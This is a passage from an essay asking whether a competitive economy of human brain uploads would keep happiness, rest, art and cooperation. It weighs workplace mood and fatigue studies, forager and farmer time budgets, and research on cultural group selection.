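The extra sales came mostly from persuading more callers to buy, not from working longer or taking fewer breaks. Happiness made almost no difference to routine order-taking, but according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), it raised productivity by closer to 20% in complex tasks such as negotiating or selling bundles of products. This gives some support to Hanson, who expects most upload jobs to be complex. But the most common answer to the weekly question was the saddest face, so a large company can evidently stay in business with many unhappy salespeople.

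A similar study in the United States found the opposite effect. *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,720 workers in nine call centres, using rain and the results of local sports teams to isolate the effect of mood. Moving up one step on a five-step scale from "frustrated" to "unstoppable" reduced the number of calls a worker handled by about 1.1 an hour, or 15%, because workers in a better mood spent more time off the phone. Call length and customer satisfaction did not change.

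This estimate is also an extrapolation, because a rainy day lowered mood by only 0.04 steps. Workers answered the mood question on only about 15% of the days they worked, although those who answered looked similar to those who didn't.

The two studies may be compatible. Coviello and colleagues measured calls, while Bellet and colleagues measured sales, and a cheerful person might sell better without picking up the phone any faster. The workers were also paid differently. Most of the Americans earned a fixed wage, and a good mood did less harm, or even helped, among those who earned more from commission. Coviello and colleagues note that 70% of workers at BT received a large performance bonus.

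It is hard to say which group uploads would resemble. Pay near subsistence leaves little room for bonuses, but an upload whose employer might stop running her has a strong incentive to work well. Bostrom wondered whether the most profitable mood would be joyful or sullen, and these results suggest that the answer may depend on the job. For example, an employer who could set moods directly might want negotiators to be cheerful and clerks to be somewhat anxious.

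### Work that seems to have a point

In *Man's search for meaning* (2008), Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego figures of 40 pieces each. Pay started at $2.00 for the first figure and fell by 11 cents for each one after that, to a minimum of 2 cents. Each student could stop at any time. Half of them saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2.

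In another of their experiments, 104 MIT students searched sheets of paper for pairs of letters. Students completed an average of 9.0 sheets when they put their names on them and the experimenter looked at each sheet before filing it. They completed 6.8 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded them. The last two figures don't differ reliably. So ignoring the work discouraged people about as much as destroying it, and a brief look was enough to keep them working longer.

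Both experiments measured how long people kept working as their pay fell, which is not quite the same as productivity. Students whose Lego figures were kept intact did not build their first figure noticeably faster than students whose figures were taken apart.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, measured the quality of people's work as well as the quantity. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through an online marketplace to mark cells in medical images, without telling them it was an experiment. They told one group that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells. They told a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest", and a third group the same thing, but also that their work would not be kept.

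About 81% of the people who thought they were helping researchers marked at least one image, compared with 76% of those who heard no reason and 72% of those who expected their work to be thrown away. People in the first group were also about 23% more likely to mark five or more images, but their work was not clearly more accurate. People who expected their work to be thrown away found about 7% fewer of the cells. Chandler and Kapelner expect similar results in other short-term work but say their findings do not easily extend to long-term jobs.

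The employer's main gain was cheaper labour. People who believed they were helping researchers worked for $1.34 an hour, 6 cents less than people who were given no reason for the work. A sense of purpose would be less useful to employers in an upload economy, because competition would already have pushed pay close to the cost of hardware, and purpose could not keep it lower for long. Employers could also copy people who were already willing to draft contracts for as long as anyone asked.

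Chandler and Kapelner also cite research by Stern, who found that recent PhD graduates wanted higher pay to take private-sector research jobs with less intellectual freedom. In effect, the graduates who chose freedom accepted lower wages in exchange. An upload who earned barely enough to pay for her hardware could not afford to do the same.

The psychologist Adam Grant's experiments with university fundraisers come closer to measuring output. Callers who had met a student whose scholarship their work helped fund later spent more time on the phone and raised more money than callers who had not. The groups were small, but the money raised is an objective measure, and the benefit was still present weeks after one short conversation.

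The best evidence from ordinary office jobs is *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial of a company's "Discover Your Purpose" programme among 2,976 white-collar employees over two years. Performance rose because low performers either left or improved. The financial returns were high, and employees shared in them through larger bonuses. But an employer who had copied only excellent workers would have few low performers who could improve or leave, so the programme might raise performance much less among uploads.

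In most of these experiments, workers needed only to believe that their work mattered. The medical images in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment were ten look-alike pictures that someone had edited, yet people worked more when they thought they were helping to fight cancer. Similarly, a law firm could have a grateful client thank an uploaded lawyer, then copy the lawyer a million times. Every copy would remember being thanked and might work harder as a result, even if her own contracts were pointless. This might satisfy someone who values feeling useful, but it would not satisfy someone who values actually being useful.

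### Engaged teams and reverse causation

Much larger studies have looked at engagement, roughly how involved in and enthusiastic about their work people are. According to the Charles Koch Foundation's *ICYMI* (2025), the polling company Gallup has data on more than 100,000 teams, and the most engaged business units are considerably more profitable than the least engaged. A sample that large is good evidence that engagement and profit go together, but it can't show which causes the other, since people may enjoy working for a team that is doing well.

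Coviello and colleagues asked workers in the American call centres what had contributed most to their mood. Good moods went with higher productivity only when workers attributed them to their job, which suggests that doing well at work had cheered them up.

Simple comparisons can also make well-being look less useful than it is. At BT, busy weeks made workers unhappy, which hid some of the benefit of happiness. In the trial of the purpose programme, Ashraf and colleagues found that a company relying on observational data would have underestimated the programme's benefits. So it is hard to know whether the engagement studies exaggerate the effect, and data on more teams would not settle the question.

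Share prices provide somewhat better evidence. Bellet and colleagues cite Edmans's finding that companies on a list of the best places to work in America later had higher long-run stock returns than others in their industries. Because these returns came after the companies were listed, they are less likely to have caused the workers' satisfaction. But good managers might have produced both the satisfaction and the returns.

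### How much rest a working day needs

The economist John Pencavel analysed records of how many parts British munition workers finished during the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to roughly 50 hours a week, but beyond that each extra hour added less. If the same were true of uploads, one who worked Hanson's 12-hour day would reach 50 hours on the fifth day of the week.

Trials of a four-day week are more recent but provide weaker evidence. Companies in these trials have generally said that they maintained their performance, and workers have reported less burnout. But the companies usually volunteered, and much of the evidence was self-reported by managers and workers. People would have to get 25% more done each day to produce as much in four days as they did in five, and their reports of feeling productive are not good evidence of such an increase.

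The benefits of short breaks are also less certain than Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias. In a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments by Albulescu and colleagues, breaks of up to ten minutes made people feel more energetic and less tired but had no clear overall effect on performance. People doing very demanding work may need longer breaks.

Hanson's book gives specific figures, which Slate Star Codex quotes. Mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for every minute of work, and rest restores about 1% a minute. If someone works for w minutes and then rests for r minutes, she fully recovers when

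0.1 × w = 1 × r

so she needs one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work. Breaks then take up 1/11 of the day, or about 9%, which Hanson rounds to one-tenth. In a 12-hour day, that is about 65 minutes.

If these figures hold all day, a worker would get about 38% more done in 12 hours by resting for six minutes after every hour of work. Without breaks, she would be 72% less productive by the end of the day than when she started, and would average 64% of her fresh rate. With the breaks, she would average 97% of that rate while working, or 88% if the breaks are included.

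The same amount of rest could come in many short breaks or a few long ones. In Saez Marti's mathematical model in *Take a Break*, the best breaks are evenly spaced and long enough for a full recovery. They should also be frequent, unless workers need time to get back into the task, in which case they should be less so. Hanson similarly expects uploads to take a break at least every hour or two.

Other assumptions imply much more rest. Darden's *Time to Get Some Rest* describes a model by Baucells and Zhao and applies it to someone who spends ten hours grading exams. If she can take three breaks, her best plan is to work for two hours, rest for 45 minutes, work for 105 minutes, rest for 45 minutes, and so on. The first two breaks total 90 minutes, whereas Hanson's figures imply less than an hour of rest in the whole ten hours. The grading example is a calculation, not an experiment. In *It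 Is Time to Get Some Rest*, Baucells and Zhao compared their model with real data on the speeds of competitive swimmers.

In his figures, Hanson also treats all fatigue as something a short break can fix. In Well+Good's *There Are 2 Distinct Types of Fatigue*, the researcher Matthew Apps describes one kind that goes away after a short break and another that accumulates over the day. By the end of his study, people wanted a larger reward for the same effort than at the start. If that is right, someone who works day after day needs considerably more rest than a six-minute break every hour.

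### Replacing rest with fresh copies

Fatigue matters much less to an employer who can keep restarting a saved, rested copy, as the hospital can with its uploaded surgeon. By Hanson's figures, a fresh copy working for an hour without a break would average 97% of peak performance, while a worker working all day with proper breaks would average 88%. Fresh copies would therefore do 10% more work per hour of hardware.

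Sleep makes the difference much larger. Suppose an upload works 12 hours a day, including breaks, and spends the other 12 on sleep and leisure. Each day, she does as much work as she would in 10.6 hours if she stayed fresh. On the same hardware, a series of copies who each run for an hour would do 23.3 such hours of work, or 2.2 times as much. This is close to Hanson's estimate that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects employers to design many tasks to last about an hour, partly because of fatigue.

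The thousand copies of an upload on holiday that Slate Star Codex describes would probably not work for 24 hours without a break. If fatigue kept building up at Hanson's rate, each copy could do nothing useful after 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours). A sensible employer would give them breaks or replace them before then.

It is unclear how much the copies' lack of leisure should count as a loss. A copy who lasted only an hour might never feel tired, but she would have no holidays to look forward to. Workplace studies can't show how she would feel about this, because their participants expected to go home afterwards.

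A lawyer who had advised the same client for years might still be worth keeping for what she remembered. By the calculation above, though, her memories would have to make an hour of her work worth about 2.2 times as much as an hour of a fresh copy's work.

Notes passed from one copy to the next would make it even harder for the experienced lawyer to compete. If each fresh copy spent the first ten minutes of her hour reading them, the copies' advantage would fall only from 2.2 to about 1.8. Notes might be enough for a standard contract, but they would probably leave out much of what the experienced lawyer knew about her client's temperament or why an earlier deal had failed. She could also learn from her mistakes over many years, while a series of identical copies might keep repeating the same one.

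### Whether happiness would survive direct mood control

The happiness experiments give some reason to doubt that competition would protect a good life. Workers at BT sold more when the weather outside their windows was less gloomy. The extra sales did not come from new friends, more interesting work or longer holidays. Oswald and colleagues got a similar benefit from a comedy clip. If such small changes in mood make people more productive, an employer who could adjust an upload's mood directly might get the same benefit without giving her anything else she valued.

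Suppose the uploaded contract lawyer from the earlier examples pays $5,000 a year for hardware and earns $6,000 by working 12 hours a day. Suppose also that spending one of those hours with friends instead would make her one point happier, and that this would raise her hourly output by 12%, as it did for sales at BT. She would work 8% fewer hours but earn about $6,160. She would have more money left after paying for hardware, so her lineage could grow faster than one whose members were lonely.

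Suppose a rival gets the same extra point of happiness from a mood edit that uses no running time. The rival still works 12 hours and earns $6,720. After paying for hardware, the rival has $1,720 left for new copies, while the lawyer has $1,160. If both spend all of it on copying, her lineage grows only about two-thirds as fast. An hour with friends gives her an advantage over an unhappy worker, but puts her at a disadvantage against a rival who can edit moods.

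Mood control might not work this well. Moods partly reflect what is happening, so a negotiator who always felt delighted might not notice that a deal was going badly. Her employer might need a more sophisticated edit that let her good mood respond to events. Friends at work could also help her in ways that have little to do with mood, such as warning her about a difficult client or telling her that her argument was weak. An edit that only made her happier would not replace this advice, although another module might.

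The evidence is strongest that pleasant feelings raise productivity in jobs that involve persuading people, and that rest does so in jobs where the same mind has to keep learning. The evidence is weaker for a sense of purpose, which seems to make people more willing to work but does not reliably make their work better. None of these experiments tested whether art, romance or leisure enjoyed for its own sake makes anyone more productive. An employer of uploaded lawyers could therefore act on all of this evidence by keeping them cheerful, rested and convinced that their work matters, without giving them any life outside it.

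## What the leisure and art of foragers and farmers show

Workplace studies suggest that employers could keep uploads productive without giving them much life outside work, but history looks more encouraging. Most people who have ever lived were poor, many of them close to subsistence, and they competed with their neighbours for land and food. They still sang, danced, told stories, worshipped and fell in love. If people kept doing these things through thousands of years of poverty and competition, perhaps uploads would too.

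Hanson uses a version of this argument in *This is the Dream Time*, where he compares our poor descendants to foraging ancestors whose behaviour was mostly adaptive. But whether the argument applies to uploads depends largely on why poor people had time to sing. If singing helped them survive, it might help uploads too, but if they sang when they had nothing more useful to do, uploads might never have that free time.

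### How much foragers work

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that hunter-gatherers were affluent, because they wanted little and could get it easily. Anthropologists had previously assumed that they toiled all day just to stay alive. Much of Sahlins's evidence came from Richard Lee, who spent four weeks in 1964 recording when the adults of a !Kung camp in the Kalahari Desert went out for food and when they came back. They went out on about two and a half days a week, or 15 to 20 hours, depending on how long a day's work lasted.

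The figure is low mainly because Lee left out toolmaking and housework, such as cooking and fetching water. Kaplan points out in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* that when Lee later added them, the total rose to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. The four weeks also ended just before the leanest months of the year.

The other main study Sahlins relied on has worse problems. In 1948 researchers in northern Australia timed nine adults and found that they spent just under four hours a day getting and preparing food, but the group had no children to feed. According to Kaplan, the researchers had picked them up at a mission station and persuaded them to live off the land. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of the diet that they walked off to buy flour and rice.

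Kaplan also doubts Sahlins's claim that foragers want little. Sahlins infers it largely from how few hours they work, but many present-day foragers are eager to own rifles, vehicles and televisions.

Later researchers used better methods. Between 1972 and 1987, anthropologists in eight small societies visited randomly chosen people at random times of day and wrote down what they were doing. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, combined 45,019 of these observations of 863 adults. They counted getting food, housework, childcare, cooking, toolmaking and learning as work, along with anything people did for pay or for sale.

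Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 to 47 hours a week by this measure, and women about 53. Men whose work was entirely commercial worked 10 to 15 hours more, while women's hours hardly changed. The Efe of central Africa, the group closest to full-time foragers, worked less than every other group but one. Bhui and colleagues can't say whether markets cause men to work longer, and few people in their data did mostly commercial work.

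These hours leave time for other things, though less than a leisured class would have. Someone who works 50 hours a week and sleeps for 56 has 62 hours left. An upload who worked Hanson's 12-hour day seven days a week and slept the same 56 hours would have 28.

### What farming and industry did to working hours

Comparisons between peoples can mislead, because peoples differ in much besides how they get their food. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta*, by Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, avoided this problem by comparing ten camps of one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. In some camps, all the work outside camp was fishing, hunting or gathering. In others, up to 80% of this work was something else, mostly labour on outsiders' rice farms. Four times a day, the researchers noted what everyone was doing.

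Adults spent about 35% of daylight at leisure, which included resting, playing and socializing. For 72% of this time they were close to at least one other adult, and about half of these companions were not relatives. Adults in camps that did more farm work had less leisure. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) reports that people who take up farming work around ten more hours a week.

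Women bore most of the loss in leisure. The trend across camps implies that the share of daylight women spent at leisure would be about 22 percentage points lower in a camp where 80% of outside work was not foraging than in one that only foraged. The trend for men was too weak to distinguish from chance. Dyble and colleagues suggest that men may already have been close to the minimum rest they needed. An upload would inherit any such need for rest, but an employer could avoid meeting it by replacing tired uploads with fresh copies.

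For medieval England, historians can't agree on how many days a year people worked. Most estimates of annual income multiply a day's wage by an assumed number of days. Weisdorf and Humphries, in *Unreal Wages?*, instead used the pay of men on annual contracts. If workers could move between the two kinds of job, then

days worked per year = a year's pay ÷ a day's wage

They conclude that earlier historians overestimated the medieval working year and underestimated the working year during the Industrial Revolution. With the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures for day wages, the method gives about 200 days a year until the mid-1600s and 400 by 1850. Nobody can work 400 days in a year, so by then the two kinds of job can't have been equivalent, and the earlier figure may be wrong too. Even if labourers did work about 200 days a year, the other 165 were not all holidays. Many labourers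 had their own land or animals to look after, and in winter there was often nobody to hire them.

Voth's *The Longest Years* estimated working hours from the testimony of witnesses, who often mentioned what they were doing at a particular time. He found that men's working hours in England increased considerably between 1760 and 1830. Bhui and colleagues quote his figures for London, where the annual total rose from about 2,300 hours to 3,300. Far more witnesses came from London than from the north, so the samples include too few farm workers. They also include few women.

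The various estimates look less contradictory beside what each of them counted:

| People | What counted as work | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung, 1964 | Getting food | 15 to 20 |
| !Kung, 1964 | Getting food, toolmaking and housework | Men 44.5, women 40.1 |
| People with no market work in eight small societies | Getting food, toolmaking, housework, childcare and learning | Men 45 to 47, women 53 |
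| Agta, 2014 | Work outside camp, chores and childcare | About 55, if daylight lasts 12 hours |
| London men during the Industrial Revolution | Work that witnesses described | 44, rising to 63 |

Working hours in industrial countries have fallen over the last century, so they don't always rise as economies develop. But if Voth is right, Londoners' hours rose by more than 40% within a lifetime or so, without anyone copying or editing a worker. People gave up a lot of leisure even though they presumably enjoyed it as much as their grandparents had.

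### Songs and stories near subsistence

Art has been more durable than leisure. In *Universality and Diversity in Human Song* (2019), Samuel Mehr and colleagues looked for music in the records of 315 societies and found it in all of them. People sang to soothe babies, heal the sick, accompany dancing and express love. The anthropologists William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer had earlier found evidence of romantic love in 147 of 166 societies. Many of these societies were small and poor, so neither music nor love requires great wealth.

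In 1974, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner took notes on 174 conversations at two camps of the !Kung, also known as the Ju/'hoansi, as Sheridan describes in *When Bushmen sit around a fire, what do they talk about?* By day, people talked mostly about practical matters and each other's behaviour, and stories made up 6% of conversations. Around the fire at night, stories made up 81%, complaints 7% and economic matters 4%.

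Most of the stories were about people the listeners knew of. According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), Wiessner thinks listeners learned the rules of marriage and kinship from the stories and gained empathy by hearing about other people's experiences. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* describes many forager stories about marriage, sharing and relations between the sexes. But the stories it compares across different peoples were chosen because they were about social norms, so the comparison can't show how common such stories are.

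If people told stories mainly to teach each other how to live together, uploads might need stories less, since copies of one lawyer would all start out knowing the same ones.

Storytelling also seems to have happened mostly when it interfered little with other work. Many forager peoples of North America, including the Crow, the Dakota and the Klamath, had customs against telling stories by day or in summer. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* suggests they had these customs because storytelling would have taken time away from getting food. On long winter nights there was little else to do.

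Some play took more time and resources. Sahlins reports that Hadza men in Tanzania spent most of the day gambling for much of the dry season, and sometimes lost the metal-tipped arrows they needed for hunting big game. They could bear these losses because getting food took the Hadza less than two hours a day on average, by one very rough estimate. An uploaded lawyer who could barely pay for her hardware would not have time or resources to spare.

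### How farming replaced foraging

From about 12,500 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently began to farm, and by 5,000 years ago farming had replaced foraging as the main human way of life. Assadi treats this as a change that competition caused and nobody chose. Farmers could get more food from the same land, so their communities were larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Over thousands of years, foragers died or were forced to move away or take up farming.

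Some foragers didn't want to farm. Sahlins reports that the Hadza, though surrounded by farmers, long refused to farm, mainly because they thought it would be too much work. A !Kung man asked why his people should plant anything when there were so many mongongo nuts.

But foragers often liked what farmers produced. Kaplan notes that the Hadza much preferred maize porridge to their own tough roots and dry berries. In 1980, after a drought brought government food aid, !Kung in one area hardly touched a good crop of mongongo nuts because most preferred maize meal. The Agta trade or sell about half their fish and meat, and a kilogram of meat gets them about 1.4 kilograms of rice, which has roughly two and a half times the calories of the meat. The Agta who work on rice farms are mostly those who live nearby and want the work.

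So many members of a society can willingly take steps that lead it somewhere few of them wanted to go. The same thing happens in Bostrom's outsourcing story, where each upload who rents a module makes a sensible purchase.

It is less clear how much farming harmed people. Assadi says early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, a claim that rests largely on signs of illness and poor diet in their skeletons. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues explained why such signs are hard to interpret. People who die quickly from a disease have no trace of it on their bones, whereas people who live with it for years may have visible damage. A cemetery full of damaged skeletons might therefore belong to the healthier population.

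Foragers were not necessarily healthy either. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"* reanalyses data from the 1960s and finds that the !Kung's nutrition and health were precarious at best. Kaplan cites estimates that half of !Kung children died and that life expectancy at birth was about 30 years.

The Agta provide better evidence of harm, because researchers can observe living people. Dyble and colleagues cite earlier findings that the more settled and agricultural camps have worse health and more child deaths, but also higher fertility. A way of life with these effects can spread even if it makes people worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forager women have five children each, half of whom survive to adulthood, and that farming women have seven, of whom 40% survive. Farming mothers lose far more children, but they raise 2.8 adults each instead of 2.5.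 After 20 generations, the ratio of farmers to foragers would be nearly ten times what it was at the start.

The values that lasted were mostly ones that people could combine with farming. Farmers could still sing while they planted rice, tell stories after dark and marry much as before, but they could no longer move camp whenever they liked. Most farming societies also gave up the political equality that the Agta and many other foragers maintain, which fits Ian Morris's argument that hierarchy helped farming communities compete. Uploads might keep whatever values fitted around their work, but they would keep very little if work took nearly all their time.

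### How disease and violence kept incomes up

Past poverty may also have been milder than the poverty uploads would face. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark explains that before the Industrial Revolution, anything that raised the death rate tended to raise survivors' incomes. A population stops growing when deaths equal births, but hunger need not be the main cause of death.

Suppose a society has 40 births a year for every 1,000 people, and disease and violence kill 25. The population stops growing when poverty kills another 15. If disease and violence disappeared and births stayed the same, the population would keep growing until poverty killed 40, which would require a much lower income. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the fourteenth century and raised wages for the survivors. This may be one reason medieval labourers could afford to work fewer days.

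Uploads can't catch the plague, and most could recover from an accident by using a backup. Employers might delete huge numbers of copies, but usually to make room for others, so the population would stay as large as the hardware allowed. Some of the leisure of past societies may have depended on misfortunes that uploads would escape.

Fewer births also raise incomes, and late marriage in England probably helped keep wages up. An enforceable limit on copying could keep uploads' wages up in the same way, without requiring any deaths.

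### Minds that nobody could edit

Farmers could breed docile cattle, but they had no way to breed workers with no interest in music. Farming took about 7,500 years to become dominant, which is only about 300 human generations. People who cared less for songs might have had slightly more surviving children, but those children would have inherited only part of this indifference and would probably have grown up among people who sang. A single employer who chose whom to copy could change the average upload much more than natural selection changed the average farmer.

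Assadi compares the traits that digital minds might lose to the feet that whales lost over millions of years after their ancestors moved into the sea. Music may have survived under farming because it was useful, or only because selection had not yet had time to remove it.

Music and storytelling are probably much older than farming, so selection would have had a long time to act against them if they had been a serious burden. This is fairly good evidence that they either helped people or did them very little harm. The difference matters a lot for uploads, because a habit that helped people might keep helping, while one that only did little harm could become a disadvantage.

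### Why foragers had hours to spare

Sahlins thought foragers stopped working because they had enough. Kaplan gives other explanations, including heat and lack of food. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rest in the shade from about 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. because they could get heatstroke in the sun. In 1974, strong winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area and heavy rain scattered the game. By August people had stopped looking for food because there was nothing worth finding, and they spent their time chatting and mending tools.

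The !Kung also expect each other to share, so someone who brings home extra food may not keep much of it. Wiessner found that men who had killed several large animals often stopped hunting for a while and let others feed them.

In all these cases, another hour of work would have brought the worker little. Suppose a forager's first four hours bring in 600 calories each. The fifth would bring in only 150 and burn 200 in extra walking, because she has already picked the nearby plants. She is better off going home to sing. An uploaded contract lawyer's twelfth hour, by contrast, would pay about as much as her first, as long as she had rested enough to do it well, because one more hour of her work would have almost no effect on the going rate for contracts.

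The larger difference is that a forager has to keep her body alive between working hours, while an upload pays for her hardware by the hour. The forager's body needs most of its food whether she is telling stories or sleeping, so an evening by the fire takes little extra food. At $5,000 for a year of continuous running, three hours of stories every evening would cost the uploaded lawyer $625 a year, and another worker could use the same hardware during those hours.

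Idle time is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison with past societies. People near subsistence fitted much of their culture into hours when they could not work because it was too dark or too hot, or because there was nothing left to gather. Uploads would have few such hours. A human lawyer waiting for a client to reply might gossip with a colleague or hum a tune, but an employer could pause an uploaded lawyer until the reply arrived, and she would not notice the wait.

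## Whether competition between groups favours cooperation

Competition might remove most leisure, such as evenings of storytelling, from uploads' lives, because employers could sell that time. It might still protect trust, fairness and honesty, since honesty takes almost no time and a firm may do better when its workers trust each other.

The main argument that competition between groups favours cooperation comes from research on why humans cooperate with strangers, which is rare among animals. Some anthropologists think cooperative norms spread because groups that hold them beat groups that don't, a process they call cultural group selection. This can happen through conquest. The Nuer of East Africa took land from their neighbours, the Dinka, because they were better organized for war, and they absorbed many of the Dinka. Conquest can spread norms without killing many people, as long as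 the losers adopt the winners' way of life. Norms can also spread through migration, when people leave a struggling group for a successful one and take up its norms, or through imitation. After users of a groundwater basin in California agreed on rules to stop draining it, nearby districts borrowed the rules.

### When a costly norm can spread

A norm that requires sacrifice is hard to sustain because people who ignore it usually do better than colleagues who follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each employ 100 uploaded lawyers, some of whom share useful leads with their colleagues. A lawyer in a firm where nobody shares leaves one copy of herself in the next round. Sharing reduces this by a tenth of a copy. Each lawyer gains half a copy if everyone in her firm shares, and proportionally less if only some do.

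In Firm A, 80 lawyers share, so each sharer leaves 1.3 copies and each non-sharer leaves 1.4. In Firm B, only 20 share, so each sharer leaves 1.0 and each non-sharer leaves 1.1.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Sharers after | 104 of 132 (79%) | 20 of 108 (19%) | 124 of 240 (52%) |

The proportion of sharers falls inside both firms but rises overall, because the firm with more of them grows faster. This depends on the firms starting with sufficiently different proportions of sharers. If they had started with 60 and 40 sharers, the overall proportion would have fallen from 50% to about 48%.

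Let b be what each lawyer gains if everyone shares, and c what sharing costs her. Let F be the fraction of all the variation in sharing that lies between firms rather than within them. F is 0 if every firm has the same mix and 1 if each firm is completely uniform but some firms share and others don't. The norm spreads if

F × (b − c) > (1 − F) × c

The left side is the advantage that sharing gives in competition between firms, and the right side is its disadvantage in competition within them. The condition simplifies to F × b > c. In the table, F is 0.36, so F × b is 0.18, which is more than the cost of 0.1.

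If the two firms carried on like this, however, sharers would peak at about 59% of the total after eight rounds and then decline, because non-sharers would keep spreading inside Firm A. For the gain to last, something would have to keep the firms different.

Conformity could keep the firms different. If newcomers copy whatever most of their colleagues do, Firm A can hire from Firm B without becoming more like it. Punishment could also help. If Firm A fined each non-sharer 0.15 of a copy, non-sharers would leave 1.25 copies each and sharers 1.3, so sharers would have the advantage even within the firm. But somebody has to collect the fines, and a lawyer who leaves this to others avoids the effort. Some communities that manage shared fisheries or forests solve this problem by letting the enforcers keep the fines.

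But punishment can support almost any norm. A firm could fine lawyers for taking an evening off just as easily as for keeping leads to themselves. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory, point out that if everyone punishes people who don't do X, each person is better off doing X, whether X helps the group or ruins it. On this version of the theory, people follow cooperative norms out of self-interest, and competition between groups only affects which of many possible norms they enforce.

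### Clans in New Guinea and states near the steppe

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of clan warfare in New Guinea to test whether groups die out often enough for conquest to matter. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they calculated that 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation. Rates among other New Guinean peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. At the median rate, half of all clans would be gone in about 95 years. A clan typically died out when it lost a war and its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

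Even with so many groups going extinct, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a norm would take at least 500 years to spread this way. Turchin thinks even this intense warfare did little to produce larger societies, because the clans that fought each other belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced one another. Turchin attributes this to the island's mountains and forests. On the open grasslands of the Eurasian steppe, one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres.

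Turchin argues that war between such peoples was the main cause of large states. In 2020 he and several colleagues, led by Thomas Currie, tested this with 3,000 years of data on the largest societies in Africa, Europe and Asia. Large societies were more common near the steppe and in places where people had farmed for longer, but not in places with better potential for farming. The study used distance from the steppe to estimate how intense warfare was, but that distance might also reflect trade or the spread of horses. Cooperation in a large society could also be rather grim, consisting mostly of paying taxes to an emperor and fighting in his wars.

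### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested a more specific prediction, that if competition between groups produced cooperative norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who share their culture than to help anyone else. They surveyed 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups in northern Kenya: the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana. These groups herd animals on overlapping land, compete for water and pasture, and raid each other's livestock.

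The participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about matters such as family life, punishment and raiding. Nearly all of them also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing animals. Each participant heard about strangers from one kind of group, such as their own clan or another ethnic group.

Handley and Mathew used the 49 statements to calculate F for each pair of groups. It was between 0.002 and 0.058 for clans and territorial sections within an ethnic group, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for different ethnic groups. By the condition above, competition between ethnic groups could spread a norm whose benefit was roughly 5 to 12 times its cost. Genes differ much less between neighbouring peoples. Among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest F for genes was 0.002, so the benefit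 would have to be 500 times the cost. People who doubt that group selection shaped human genes may therefore still accept that it shapes culture.

Cultural difference predicted cooperation quite strongly. When F rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse helping the stranger fell by almost half. Differences in norms about raiding had the largest effect. In one Turkana area, raids caused half of all deaths among adult men, and elders sometimes tried to negotiate peace. Turkana norms nevertheless encouraged raids on other ethnic groups while discouraging raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that people designing rules simply for their own benefit would have banned both kinds of raid.

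Their test is less decisive than it sounds. Everyone who heard about another ethnic group was assigned the same average value of F, except some Rendille who heard about Samburu strangers. Much of the result could therefore come from people favouring their own ethnic group, which most theories of cooperation predict. Cultural difference was also strongly correlated with geographical distance (0.93), so it is hard to be confident that only culture mattered, although distance had no significant effect in their model. Participants also reported what they thought was right, which may not be what they would have done.

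The exception was the Rendille, who were more willing to help Samburu strangers than to help Rendille from another clan, even though they had more in common with the latter. They are a small group and rely on the friendship of the stronger Samburu, so dependence on outsiders can evidently matter more than a shared culture.

### Competing firms and trusting workers

Firms fail far more often than cultures do, and an upload economy would have many firms. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele asked whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether, on the whole, people can be trusted.

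In a 2004 survey of 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more trusting, but many other differences between industries could explain that. Changes in banking law provide better evidence. From the mid-1970s, American states lifted restrictions on banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and caused more firms to open and more to close. Trust did not change for about three years after a state opened its market to out-of-state banks, then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that the reform added 1.6 percentage points a year to the share of people who trusted others.

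They also followed German workers between 2003 and 2013. People who moved to a more competitive industry tended to become more trusting, and people who moved to a less competitive one tended to become less trusting. Those who stayed where they were hardly changed on average.

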